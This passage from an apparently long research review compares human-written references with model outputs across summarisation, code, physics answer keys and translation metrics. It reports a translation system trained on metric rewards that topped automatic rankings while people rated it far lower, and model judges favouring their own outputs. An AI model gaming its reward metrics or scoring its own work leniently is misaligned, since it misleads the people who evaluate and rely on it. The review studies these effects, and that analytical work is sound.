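| DiverseSumm | Several news articles | Combined summaries | +0.38, +0.44 | +0.32, +0.38 | −0.06, −0.08 |
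| VISTA | Conference talks | Paper abstracts | +0.35, +0.39 | +0.29, +0.32 | −0.12, −0.09 |
| EurLexSum | EU legislation | Official summaries | +0.45, +0.51 | +0.38, +0.44 | −0.05, −0.05 |

The human leads on informativeness and faithfulness grew in every dataset, by 0.03 to 0.09 points. With 24 inputs per dataset, increases this small could be due to chance, but the leads clearly did not depend on the published references. They did not depend on length either, since the human references were shorter than the models' summaries. Better prompting helped the models only a little. When Liu and colleagues had the models list a document's main claims before writing, the share of informativeness comparisons won by people fell from 71% to 66%.

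The five models also served as judges, and they preferred the human references even more often than the crowd workers did, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. These figures leave out each model's votes on its own summaries. Including those votes cut Claude's deficit on faithfulness from 0.49 points to 0.26, but the human references still scored higher than every model on informativeness and faithfulness.

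Some details of the study are less convincing. According to the instructions for CNNSum, a novel may run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters and take several hours to read. Someone with two hours and no AI tools could not have read such a novel properly before summarising it. The evaluators faced the same difficulty, because they had to judge whether six summaries covered the novel's main points.

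Liu and colleagues also had the models write abstracts of the study itself, then listed eight errors in those abstracts. At least one of the eight seems not to be an error. Gemini wrote that the models' votes for themselves mainly raised their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues say this is the reverse of what they found, but in their own table those votes changed faithfulness most, by an average of 0.14 points, compared with 0.08 for coherence.

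### Why the studies disagree

Human summaries tied with those of a GPT-3 model in one study and beat those of GPT-5.4 in another. Progress in models can't explain this, because it would have made the newer model do better against people, so the comparisons themselves must differ.

The results depend a good deal on where the human references come from. They lose most heavily to model summaries when they are scraped text, and the gap shrinks or disappears when people write summaries on purpose. Most of the original references in the 2026 study were also taken from published texts, but official summaries of laws and abstracts of papers are at least meant to summarise. The results for newly written summaries are harder to explain, because crowd workers beat the best models of 2026, whereas freelance writers only matched a much weaker one. The crowd workers had two hours instead of fifteen minutes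 and could write more than 50 words, which might account for some of the difference.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how earlier studies asked the question. Evaluators who give only an overall preference may reward smooth prose and overlook missing content. Their own results are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the win rates of 66% to 90% come from overall rankings. The explanation could still be partly right, since scoring the four qualities before ranking may have made evaluators pay more attention to content, much as marking errors does in ESA. But Zhang and colleagues asked about three qualities separately, and the scraped references lost on all of them.

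Length has better support. The model judges' scores for SciNews, split into three equal groups by the length of the paper, show the human lead growing steadily:

| Papers | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | +0.18 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Middle third | +0.29 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Longest third | +0.54 | +0.57 | +0.13 |

Models tend to miss material in the middle of a long input. Even the shortest papers in the 2026 study are much longer than a typical news article, so the human summaries' lead might well vanish on the kind of text that the earlier studies used. The 2026 study doesn't include single news articles, so nobody has compared these newer models with carefully written summaries of the texts on which GPT-3 matched human summaries. Models did well on the scientific papers in the study by Fonseca and Cohen, but the evaluators read only the abstracts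 and could not notice what a summary had missed later in the paper.

Another possible explanation is that checking summaries only against the source counts true additions as errors, which penalises writers who add background. This could greatly affect the counts by Pu and colleagues. The percentages in their table imply that about 107 of the 151 human hallucinations were extrinsic, and some of these may have been true. Even if all of them were, 44 errors would remain, about the same as GPT-4's 43 errors of all kinds.

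Liu and colleagues tested the idea with four automatic methods that split a summary into separate claims and check each one. When the methods could use both the source and the web, all four gave human references higher average scores than model summaries, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they could use only the source, human references still scored about 0.06 higher in four datasets but 0.05 lower in SciNews, where journalists explain the science to lay readers. Web access therefore changed which summaries scored higher only in SciNews.

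The web check can also mislead, because official summaries, abstracts and news articles are online. A search may find the reference itself, which supports everything the reference says. The source-only results avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that human references are more accurate. They are also more relevant to training. A journalist may correctly add an explanation that the source lacks, but models trained on XSum learned to add such explanations and mostly made them up.

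The choice of evaluators may matter as much as any of this. Liu and colleagues had one expert with a doctorate score 20 examples from each dataset, then admitted only the 167 of 787 crowd workers whose scores correlated well with the expert's. They sent reminders when agreement dropped and excluded evaluators who diverged too far from the rest. Agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.07 among the evaluators who split evenly between GPT-3 and the freelance writers. The screening presumably removed many careless people, who tend to reward fluent text when they don't check a summary against a long source. It would also have removed careful people whose taste differed from the expert's. High agreement shows that the evaluators applied the same standard, but ordinary readers may have a different one.

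No study changes only one of these factors, so how much each contributes is unknown. Most plausibly, models overtook scraped references by 2022 and matched quick commissioned summaries of short news. For long or specialised documents, careful human summaries still seem to contain more of the important content and fewer errors.

### Clinical summaries

In one medical study, both the human writers and the evaluators were experts. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, asked ten physicians to compare summaries by their best model with those by medical experts for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The physicians judged the model's summary equally good in 45% of cases, better in 36%, and worse in the remaining 19%.

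The model was GPT-4, prompted with examples of experts' summaries of similar cases. It copied the experts' way of writing and still outperformed them, whereas using XSum references as prompt examples had made Instruct Davinci worse. Imitation seems to be much less of a problem when the references suit the task.

Experts wrote the human summaries, but much of the text came from routine care, where doctors write quickly. A radiologist's report has a section of detailed findings and a short conclusion, and the task was to produce the conclusion from the findings. The radiologist had also seen the scan, so the conclusion may include a correct judgement that the written findings don't support, which is a milder version of the problem with XSum. Radiology findings averaged between 52 and 160 tokens depending on the dataset, and even the doctor–patient conversations averaged only about 1,500. If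 length is part of the explanation, models should do well on inputs this short.

A 2025 review, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, objects that the study's design and method of evaluation don't justify the claim that models outperform experts. It argues that a clinical summary has to serve a particular reader and purpose, and that an evaluation must define both first. The wider evidence is also limited. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting such studies, notes that only two of the 30 studies in the review tested a model on data from another institution or population, and only one analysed the risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

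*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) compared model and specialist summaries of an international consensus on rehabilitation after meniscus injuries and found no significant difference in their ratings. The study used only one source document, so it can't establish that models and experts summarise equally well in general, but it gives no sign that the experts' summaries would have been better to train on.

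## Human-written code checked by tests and code analysis

Researchers can check code by running it, whereas to judge a summary they have to ask readers, who give different answers. A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the correct output. Researchers can also time the program, and they can run the same tests on human and model solutions.

A program that passes ten tests may fail on an eleventh input. The expected outputs often come from running a human solution, so any errors in that solution carry over into the tests. Passing also doesn't show that other programmers can understand or extend the code, or that it is secure against attacks that nobody tested. Researchers mostly assess these qualities with static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. An analyser applies the same rules to everybody's code, but some of those rules may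 have little to do with code quality.

### Errors in reference solutions

HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 small Python problems, each with a description, a human-written solution and usually fewer than ten tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extended it using their system, EvalPlus. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem and altered these automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list, until the average problem had 764 tests. They also rewrote every solution and looked for inputs on which the old and new versions disagreed.

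They found defects in 18 of the original solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size. One faulty program, written to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999. Its author wanted to reject day 31 only in months with 30 days but left out a pair of brackets, so Python applied the limit to every month. None of the original tests revealed the mistake.

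The human solutions were still more reliable than the models of the time. About 91% of the human solutions gave correct results, whereas GPT-4 solved 88% of the problems according to the original tests but only 76% according to the extended ones. This has probably changed, since Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, describes the strongest current models as near the ceiling on HumanEval+, the corrected version of HumanEval with the extra tests. However, Kadam also considers it likely that models have seen the benchmark's contents during training.

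SWE-bench uses larger tasks. It gives the model a reported problem in a real software project and asks for a patch, a set of changes that fixes it. The reference is the patch that the project's developers wrote, and the tests come from the same project. The tests can reject a good patch if they depend on a detail found only in the developers' patch, and they can accept a bad one if they check too little. The developers' patches may also be in the models' training data. Kadam reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the most cited version, in February 2026 because it was "increasingly contaminated". By September the leading system had reached 97%. A score that high may come partly from memorizing the human patches, so it is weak evidence that the model writes better ones.

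### Speed

HumanEval's solutions were written to show what a correct program does, and there was little reason to make them fast. In *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had an expert write the fastest solutions possible for 142 of the problems. One problem is to compute the $n$-th Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Applying this definition naively takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$. The solution in HumanEval+ takes about $n$ steps, while the expert's takes a number proportional to the logarithm of $n$.

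Qiu and colleagues ran each program on progressively larger inputs. If the time limit is $T$, the program's slowest run at a given input size takes $t$, and the expert's takes $t^*$, the program's score at that size is

$$\frac{T - t}{T - t^*}$$

or 0 if it runs out of time. A weighted average over the input sizes gives the program's efficiency score. Incorrect programs get 0, and the expert's solutions get 1 by definition.

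| | Correct programs | Efficiency, all programs | Efficiency, correct programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's solutions | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HumanEval+ solutions | 97.2% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval solutions | 90.8% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 83.1% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.6% | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The last column divides the average efficiency score by the share of correct programs, which removes the effect of the zeros given to incorrect ones. On that measure, GPT-4 already scored slightly higher than HumanEval's human solutions in 2024. Part of its lead may come from failing more of the hard problems, where efficient solutions are also harder to find. Both scored far below the expert, and 34 of the HumanEval solutions ran out of time on the larger inputs.

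Models do much worse when the human solutions they are compared with are fast. In *EffiBench* (2024), which uses problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode, only 0.23% of the correct programs by Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were more efficient than the human solution. According to Kadam, GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the human ones on average. Qiu and colleagues criticise the benchmark for relying mostly on random inputs, on which a slow algorithm can look fast, and for mishandling programs that run out of time. Both flaws make slow code look better than it is, so correcting them would probably increase the human lead.

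The comparison changes again when a model can make several attempts and keep the fastest program that passes the tests. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, collected C++ programs from people who had submitted a correct solution to a contest problem and later a faster one. The model had to speed up the earlier program, and the later one served as the reference. They timed everything on a simulated processor to avoid random variation, because comparisons of identical programs on real hardware had shown an average "speedup" of 1.12 times.

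The human edits in the test set made programs 3.66 times as fast on average. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on human edits and some synthetic ones, made them 3.02 times as fast with one attempt and 6.86 times with eight, so whether it beat the average programmer depends on the number of attempts allowed. The human edits were also selected, because Shypula and colleagues left out those that failed the tests or saved less than 10% of the running time.

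They also compared the fastest programs from each side, drawing on roughly 950 model programs and 2,900 correct human submissions per problem. The best human submissions for each problem gave an average speedup of 9.56 times, and the model's best gave 9.64 times. For a developer choosing training targets, that small difference matters less than the gap between the average human reference, at 3.66 times, and the best human submissions, at 9.56 times. The developer could have found the faster human programs by timing them.

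Newer models have not clearly caught up with the best human code. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code.

### Bugs and code smells

Two studies from 2025 used static analysers to compare human and model code and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, compared GPT-4o with human solutions to Python problems from APPS, a dataset from programming contest and practice sites. They used SonarQube, which separates bugs, which are likely to make a program misbehave, from code smells. Code smells are signs of poor design in code that may still work, such as duplicated lines or unused imports. They conclude that the model's code has fewer bugs overall but sometimes introduces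 structural problems on competition-level tasks.

Their percentages are shares of all the problems that SonarQube found in four sets of code, not rates per program. The four sets are the human solutions, GPT-4o's answers to a plain prompt, its answers to a prompt with sample solutions, and the answers of a fine-tuned version. The bug percentages are all multiples of one small fraction, so the counts can be recovered.

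| Difficulty | Bugs, human | Bugs, GPT-4o with plain prompt | Share of smells, human | Share of smells, GPT-4o with plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 57 | 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Interview | 301 | 14 | 28% | 33% |
| Competition | 69 | 1 | 40% | 32% |

SonarQube found 427 bugs in the human solutions and 20 in GPT-4o's. But when Santa Molison and colleagues ran 15 programs from each set, all the human programs passed their tests and only 8 of GPT-4o's did. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to show that SonarQube's bug count is a poor guide to whether a program works. Contest participants need a correct answer and gain nothing from tidy code, which may explain why their programs pass tests but break many of SonarQube's rules.

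The structural faults in competition-level code were smells that SonarQube rates as critical. Critical smells in GPT-4o's code made up 7.4% of all smells at competition level, and those in the human solutions made up 5.0%. The study's table shows that these faults were less common in the human code, although the abstract describes them as absent from it.

The fine-tuned version had about 7 bugs per 100 questions, although its code appears to be the cleanest because it had only 34 bugs in total, over 480 questions. If the human solutions cover all 10,000 questions in the dataset, as the study's description suggests, they have about 4 bugs per 100, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt has 0.2. Training on 240 human solutions may therefore have made the model more likely to write what SonarQube counts as bugs, whereas the study concludes the opposite.

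*Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) found that human code was cleaner than the models' code on 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The human references were the textbooks' solutions and highly rated answers by professional programmers. Three code analysers found an average of 19.4 code smells in each reference and 31.7 in each program by GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex or Falcon-7B, 63% more.

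Most of that increase comes from one indentation rule, which the references broke 11.1 times per program and the models 20.7 times. Each instance counts separately, so a model that consistently indents by a different number of spaces than the rule requires can break it on many lines of the same program. An automatic formatter would fix this in seconds. Without the indentation rule, the models' excess falls from 63% to 32%.

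More than a third of what remains comes from a rule against unused classes, which the models' programs broke about once each and the references never broke. Most of these tasks need only one class, so this probably reflects how the programs were packaged more than how well they were designed. The models' programs also had more undocumented code, overlong lines and unexplained numbers, which are more plausible signs of worse code.

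The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On introductory and interview problems, GPT-4o's code also had more smells than the human solutions when it was given a plain prompt. Human code's large disadvantage in the Python study was in bugs, which Paul and colleagues did not count separately. They also used references written for other programmers to read, unlike contest solutions, and models older and weaker than GPT-4o.

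Neither set of smell counts tracks correctness. Falcon had the fewest smells of the four models in the Java study, but only 47% of its programs passed the tests, compared with 74% for Gemini.

### Current models and security

Kadam's experiments with newer models give more reason to distrust these counts. When models repeatedly revised their code to fix issues reported by an analyser, the number of issues fell, but a model judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. Simply asking for high-quality code increased the number of maintainability issues. A developer who chose between human and model programs by counting reported issues could easily get worse training data.

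The most direct comparison with people in Kadam's review comes from *SlopCodeBench*, in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source Python projects and had twice as much structural erosion, a measure of how a program's design deteriorates. Verbosity and erosion both tended to increase as the agents added features. Established open-source projects are a demanding standard, because their developers have had time to clean up the code and abandoned projects are less likely to be included. The comparison is still relevant, because a model can write a better short function than the average person and still be worse at keeping a large program in order.

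Human code is an unsafe standard for security. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran three analysers on a collection of about 150,000 Python files from GitHub before using it for training. The analysers flagged 42,753 vulnerabilities in 26,147 files, more than one file in six. Some of these are probably false alarms, but any model trained on public code learns from many insecure examples.

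This doesn't mean that models write safer code. Kadam finds that leading agents produce working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark based on real projects. That figure isn't comparable to one file in six, because the tasks and detection methods differ. Kadam also describes a study in which Asare and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, situations where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the later fix, but not every time. This is weak evidence that Copilot does better than people, because the study included only cases where people had failed, which made the human failure rate 100%.

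### Commit messages and review comments

Developers also write text about code, and no test can check it. A good commit message (the note a developer attaches to a change) explains what changed and why, but many developers write theirs in a hurry for colleagues who already know the context.

*Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), by Xue and colleagues, examined MCMD, the most widely used dataset for training and testing models on this task. Its messages come straight from software projects, and many omit what changed or why. In *Using Large Language Models for Commit Message Generation* (2024), human participants judged a language model's message the best in 78% of 366 cases. The study also concludes that existing metrics measure quality poorly. If a developer's message is just "fix bug", a reference-based metric penalises a model for explaining which bug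 was fixed and how.

Like the journalists who wrote XSum's opening sentences, the developer knows things that the input doesn't contain. The changed lines show what the developer did, but the reason may have come from a customer's complaint or a conversation. A model can supply a plausible reason, and an evaluator who sees only the code can't tell whether it is true. Models may therefore beat these references partly by sounding more informative than they are. Their advantage should be more reliable when they describe what changed, which anyone can check against the code.

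Code review comments, in which developers criticise each other's changes before accepting them, have a similar origin. A remark such as "same here" may be clear to the person who receives it but teaches a model little about reviewing code, a problem studied in *Too Noisy to Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025). Developers write such comments when they have no reason to explain the code to a stranger, so these poor references don't show that developers are bad at explaining code.

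### Errors in physics answer keys

Answers to physics problems can often be checked as definitely as a program's output. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, uses 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics and finds that the best current agents can do this kind of calculation accurately. When models are that good, an answer that differs from the key may mean that the key is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations and showed that models were close to saturating leading benchmarks. It also cites *SciCode-Verified*, an audit that found defects in a scientific programming benchmark that had made models look less capable than they were.

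Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. If the key to a 100-problem test is wrong on four problems, a model that solves 60 loses about 40 points through its own mistakes and two or three because of the key. A model that solves 98, including those four, loses two points through its own mistakes and four because of the key, so most of its answers marked wrong are correct.

Checking only these answers will miss any error that the model shares with the person who wrote the key, because their answers match. EvalPlus has the same weakness, because it detects a faulty program only when another version behaves differently. The remaining errors can also affect training. If a developer gives a reward of 1 for matching the key and 0 otherwise, then wherever the key is wrong, the model gets 0 for a correct answer and 1 for repeating the human mistake.

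## References scored by automatic metrics and model judges

There is no definitive test of whether a translation is right, and careful human evaluation is slow and expensive. Many claims that model outputs are now better than human references therefore rest on automatic scores, which depend on which qualities the metric scores highly.

### The scores for FLORES-200

Xu and colleagues used two reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, to compare FLORES-200 reference translations with translations by ALMA-13B-LoRA and GPT-4. They scored 2,009 sentences in each of ten directions, between English and each of German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, and calculated the percentage of sentences for which each model's translation outscored the reference.

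| | KIWI-XXL | Beats reference | XCOMET | Beats reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English: references | 85.31 | | 88.82 | |
| Into English: ALMA | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| Into English: GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| From English: references | 87.85 | | 94.42 | |
| From English: ALMA | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| From English: GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

The models outscore the references by three to six points for translation into English, but the references lead on both metrics for translation from English, with GPT-4 barely behind. The scores from English are the fairer comparison because the into-English data reverse original and translation, as in the Martelly example.

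The reversal doesn't explain the whole gap. Xu and colleagues also scored WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022, whose source texts are originals. GPT-4's translations into English still beat those references by 2.5 points on KIWI-XXL and 3.6 on XCOMET, compared with 3.9 and 5.8 on FLORES.

But people might not agree. Professional evaluators ranked the 2022 English–Russian reference first of 16, yet it scored lower than that year's winning system on both metrics (84.62 against 87.01 on KIWI-XXL, and 94.17 against 94.79 on XCOMET).

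It isn't surprising that KIWI and XCOMET would err together, since both belong to the COMET series from the translation company Unbabel and both learned to predict human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues looked for translations that different metrics ranked more than half the table apart. Smaller versions of KIWI and XCOMET disagreed this much about 11,000 times, compared with about 22,000 times for XCOMET and a model judge using Cohere's Command A. Agreement between two related metrics shows that a result isn't specific to one of them, but it can't rule out a preference they share.

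Xu and colleagues checked for metric bias, but only in the improved model they later trained. Four bilingual speakers compared that model's translations with its predecessor's, and nobody rated the references.

### What the scores reward

One possible shared preference is for text that reads well. Lavie and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones on WMT's 2025 translations. For system rankings, they measured how often a metric and the human evaluators agreed about which of two systems was better, where guessing would score about 0.5. COMETKiwi22, an older and smaller relative of KIWI-XXL, scored 0.526. A metric deliberately limited to the translation, without the source or the reference, scored 0.572. Access to the source apparently gave COMETKiwi22 no advantage. The translations were long paragraphs, some in the wrong language, so COMETKiwi22 may do better on single sentences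 like those in FLORES.

Metrics and model judges may also favour translations that follow the source closely. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites recent findings that reference-free metrics score literal translations of idioms higher and that model judges may penalise creative solutions in literature. This tendency has limits, since Kocmi and colleagues found that copying source text into a translation lowers its score on a version of KIWI.

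In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and machine translations of the same literary passages and, when they clearly agreed, usually favoured the human version. All the automatic measures, however, gave the machine version a better average. One of them, a model judge designed for literature, gave the machine version an average of 0.996 and the human version 0.920. The measures correlated negatively with readers' preferences (−0.075 to −0.318), so choosing the version with the lower score would have matched those preferences slightly better than choosing the one with the higher score.

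Model judges can also favour their own output, as Claude did when it scored summaries. In *DiscoX* (2025), which tests translation in expert domains, OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, while human experts ranked them third. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such bias, so not every model judge has it.

*MITRA-Swarm* (2026) describes a translation system that has an internal judge and is scored by a separate one. In all 12 conditions tested, the internal judge scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than the separate judge did. The study calls this self-preference, but the internal judge may be more lenient in general, or the system may have kept the outputs that this judge scored highly. The study also found that in 96.4% of cases, a judge's overall score differed from the score implied by the errors it had marked, by 16 points on average.

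A human reference can't benefit from self-preference, so this bias can only lower its position. Judges also score references inaccurately for other reasons. The organisers of WMT's 2025 campaign had GPT-4.1 and Command A score the human references in 13 language pairs. The references that reached the winning cluster in the human evaluation averaged 78.0, and those that missed it averaged 77.4. Scores from different languages are not strictly comparable, but a useful check should have separated the two groups more clearly. The Icelandic reference, which human evaluators ranked alone in first place, got the second-lowest score. Command A rated it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, probably because Cohere had not optimised Command A for Icelandic.

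### A system trained on the metrics

Metrics become less reliable when developers train systems to score well on them. The clearest case is Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT 2025. To choose systems for human evaluation, the organisers combined five automatic scores for most language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic scores in 15 of the 16 pairs that people then evaluated. Of those 15, human evaluators gave it the highest average only in English–Korean, and it reached the winning cluster in three.

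In each pair below, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best possible automatic rank, 1.0.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best system, human score | Best system's automatic rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | Algharb, 88.4 | 4.2 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 4.4 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 2.5 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 1.8 |
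| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 6.7 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training caused the gap. Tencent had used reinforcement learning, with rewards from the largest version of XCOMET and from DeepSeek V3 judging with the GEMBA prompts. The automatic ranking included a smaller XCOMET and two GEMBA judges that used other models. Changing the size of the metric or the model behind the judge evidently wasn't enough to make the evaluation independent of the training.

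With only 7 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs. It was a good system for its size, but the metrics greatly overrated it. The Egyptian Arabic result is a different kind of failure, because the system that ranked first on automatic metrics produced output that people found almost worthless. Reference-free metrics tend not to detect when a translation is in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, because their input doesn't specify the target language.

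Lavie and colleagues tested the explanation by leaving out systems that had probably been tuned to metrics. Agreement with human rankings of the systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, an obvious target for tuning. It hardly changed for chrF, which counts shared character sequences (0.789 to 0.786), or for GPT-4.1 as a judge (0.849 to 0.840). This pattern is consistent with tuning having distorted the COMET scores in particular.

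There is no sign that anyone had tuned GPT-4 to KIWI-XXL or XCOMET, so tuning probably doesn't explain its lead on FLORES. It could explain some of the lead of ALMA-R, which Xu and colleagues trained on preferences from those two metrics. ALMA-R also outscored WMT's references for translation from English, by 85.74 to 83.47 on KIWI-XXL.

### Post-edited references and references written from scratch

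A model judge can rank one kind of human translation first and another in the middle. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted GPT-4.1 mini three times for each translation, once each to find errors of meaning, errors in the language, and inconsistent names or terms. The prompt for errors of meaning included the source, while the other two showed only the translation. Each error lowered the score by one to four points.

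Human post-editing of machine output had an average rank of 1.3 across the six language pairs that included it, the best of any entry. Human translation from scratch averaged 13.3 across seven pairs. Only Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both, and in each the post-edited version ranked first and the version from scratch fifteenth.

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. Post-editing may produce a more polished text, whereas a translation from scratch is closer to a first draft. Alternatively, the judge may penalise freer translations but not those that keep the structure of the source, as post-edited ones usually do. They had no human scores to help decide between the two explanations.

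The 2025 results give the second explanation some support. People ranked that year's translations from scratch into Icelandic and Estonian first, but the judge ranked the 2026 ones eighth and ninth. The texts, translators and systems had all changed, so better systems may account for some of the drop. Comparing the points lost for meaning with those lost for language would be a better test, because only the prompt for scoring meaning included the source.

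### When the reference is the worse text

Reference-based metrics can make the opposite mistake when an output improves on the reference. Suppose a German sentence means that a bridge will stay closed until Monday for repairs, and the human translator leaves out the repairs:

- Reference: "The bridge is closed until Monday"
- Complete translation: "The bridge is closed until Monday for repairs"
- Wrong translation: "The bridge is closed until Sunday"

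BLEU checks what share of an output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference:

| Length of sequence | Complete translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| 2 words | 5 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 words | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 words | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

BLEU multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. It also penalises outputs shorter than the reference, but neither translation is shorter. The complete translation scores 0.68 and the wrong one 0.76, because two correct extra words lower the score more than the wrong day does.

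Metrics that learn from human ratings can look past wording, and some also see the source, so they might notice that the reference is at fault. *REBEAL*, by the same three researchers as FACET, tests this by damaging references on purpose. It takes 705 English segments with post-edited references in German, Chinese and Korean and damages each reference in seven ways. It then scores the same machine translation against the clean and the damaged reference. The violation rate is the share of segments for which the damaged reference gives the higher score:

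| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Passages left in English | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into a third language | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| Replaced by a neighbouring segment | 0% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
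| Names swapped | 98% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 23% |

A low rate means that the metric lowered the score of an unchanged translation when the reference got worse, which is the mistake in the bridge example. Most of these rates are therefore less reassuring than they look. When the reference contained an extra segment with no basis in the source, translations that rightly lacked it lost 13 points on chrF and 7.2 points on MetricX's 25-point scale. When the reference contained typing errors, translations lost 8.1 points on MetricX and 0.33 on XCOMET, which runs from 0 to 1. *REBEAL* says that a metric should ignore typing errors, yet its measures count these losses as success.

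The study's main finding, the result for swapped names, needs caution. Replacing a name in a reference should make it less similar to a translation that has the right name, but chrF scores rose by 43 points on average. They rose by 49 points when few names changed and by 33 when many did. That pattern would make sense if the damaged references came from different translations that were much closer to the system's output, and each swap removed some of that similarity.

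The study's full example supports the same conclusion. The clean German reference contains no name, and the damaged one, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", is worded differently. The damaged one looks like a translation meaning "Fully charged, it lasts about 4 hours" in which the software mistook the first word for a name. If this is typical, the 98% for chrF shows little about how it handles wrong names. XCOMET and MetricX may also handle them better than their rates suggest, since their average scores fell.

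This doubt applies less to the learned metrics' tolerance of references in a third language, and that tolerance affects rankings. When *REBEAL* ranked nine translation systems against such references, XCOMET and MetricX each reversed the order of three or four of the 36 system pairs, depending on the language.

*REBEAL* also looks at natural errors, using the two human translations in WMT's 2024 English–German data. It treats one as the output and the other as the reference, and keeps only the 288 segments where the output has no marked error. The chrF score of these error-free translations averaged 59.9 where the reference was also clean and 52.2 where it was flawed. But the score from KIWI-XXL, which doesn't use the reference, also fell, so the segments with flawed references were probably harder. The study also reports correlations with human scores on these segments, but they are hard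 to interpret because the human scores should all be the same if every translation is free of errors.

### How much references still help

Despite these problems, the 2025 comparison by Lavie and colleagues gives good reasons to keep references. The three best metrics for judging individual segments were YiSi-1 (0.558), chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553), all of which used references and none of which was trained on human ratings. GPT-4.1, judging without references, ranked systems best but scored only 0.489 on segments. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the simple metrics surprising and don't have a full explanation for it.

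Comparing versions of the same metric isolates the effect of the reference better:

| | Ranking systems | Judging segments |
|---|---|---|
| TASER with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER without reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 without reference | 0.681 | 0.524 |

The reference helped in every case, even though human translations were not in the winning cluster for most language pairs that year. A translation can show what a difficult phrase means without being the best one available.

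The quality of the reference still matters. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which the human translation alone ranked first with three in which it ranked low. In the second group, the metrics that rely most on similarity to the reference, including BLEU and chrF, had 0.14 to 0.16 lower agreement with people about system rankings. Several reference-free judges had higher agreement, by similar amounts. The groups are small and differ in other ways, but bad references would produce this pattern.

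Results are mixed on whether references help model judges. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), showing the judge a reference raised its correlation with human ratings on all five qualities tested, by 0.02 to 0.05, with the largest gain in fidelity to the source. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), which studies translations tailored to a particular audience, adding a reference changed the correlation by less than 0.07, with no consistent direction. A reference probably helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, such as the established name for a local custom or dish.

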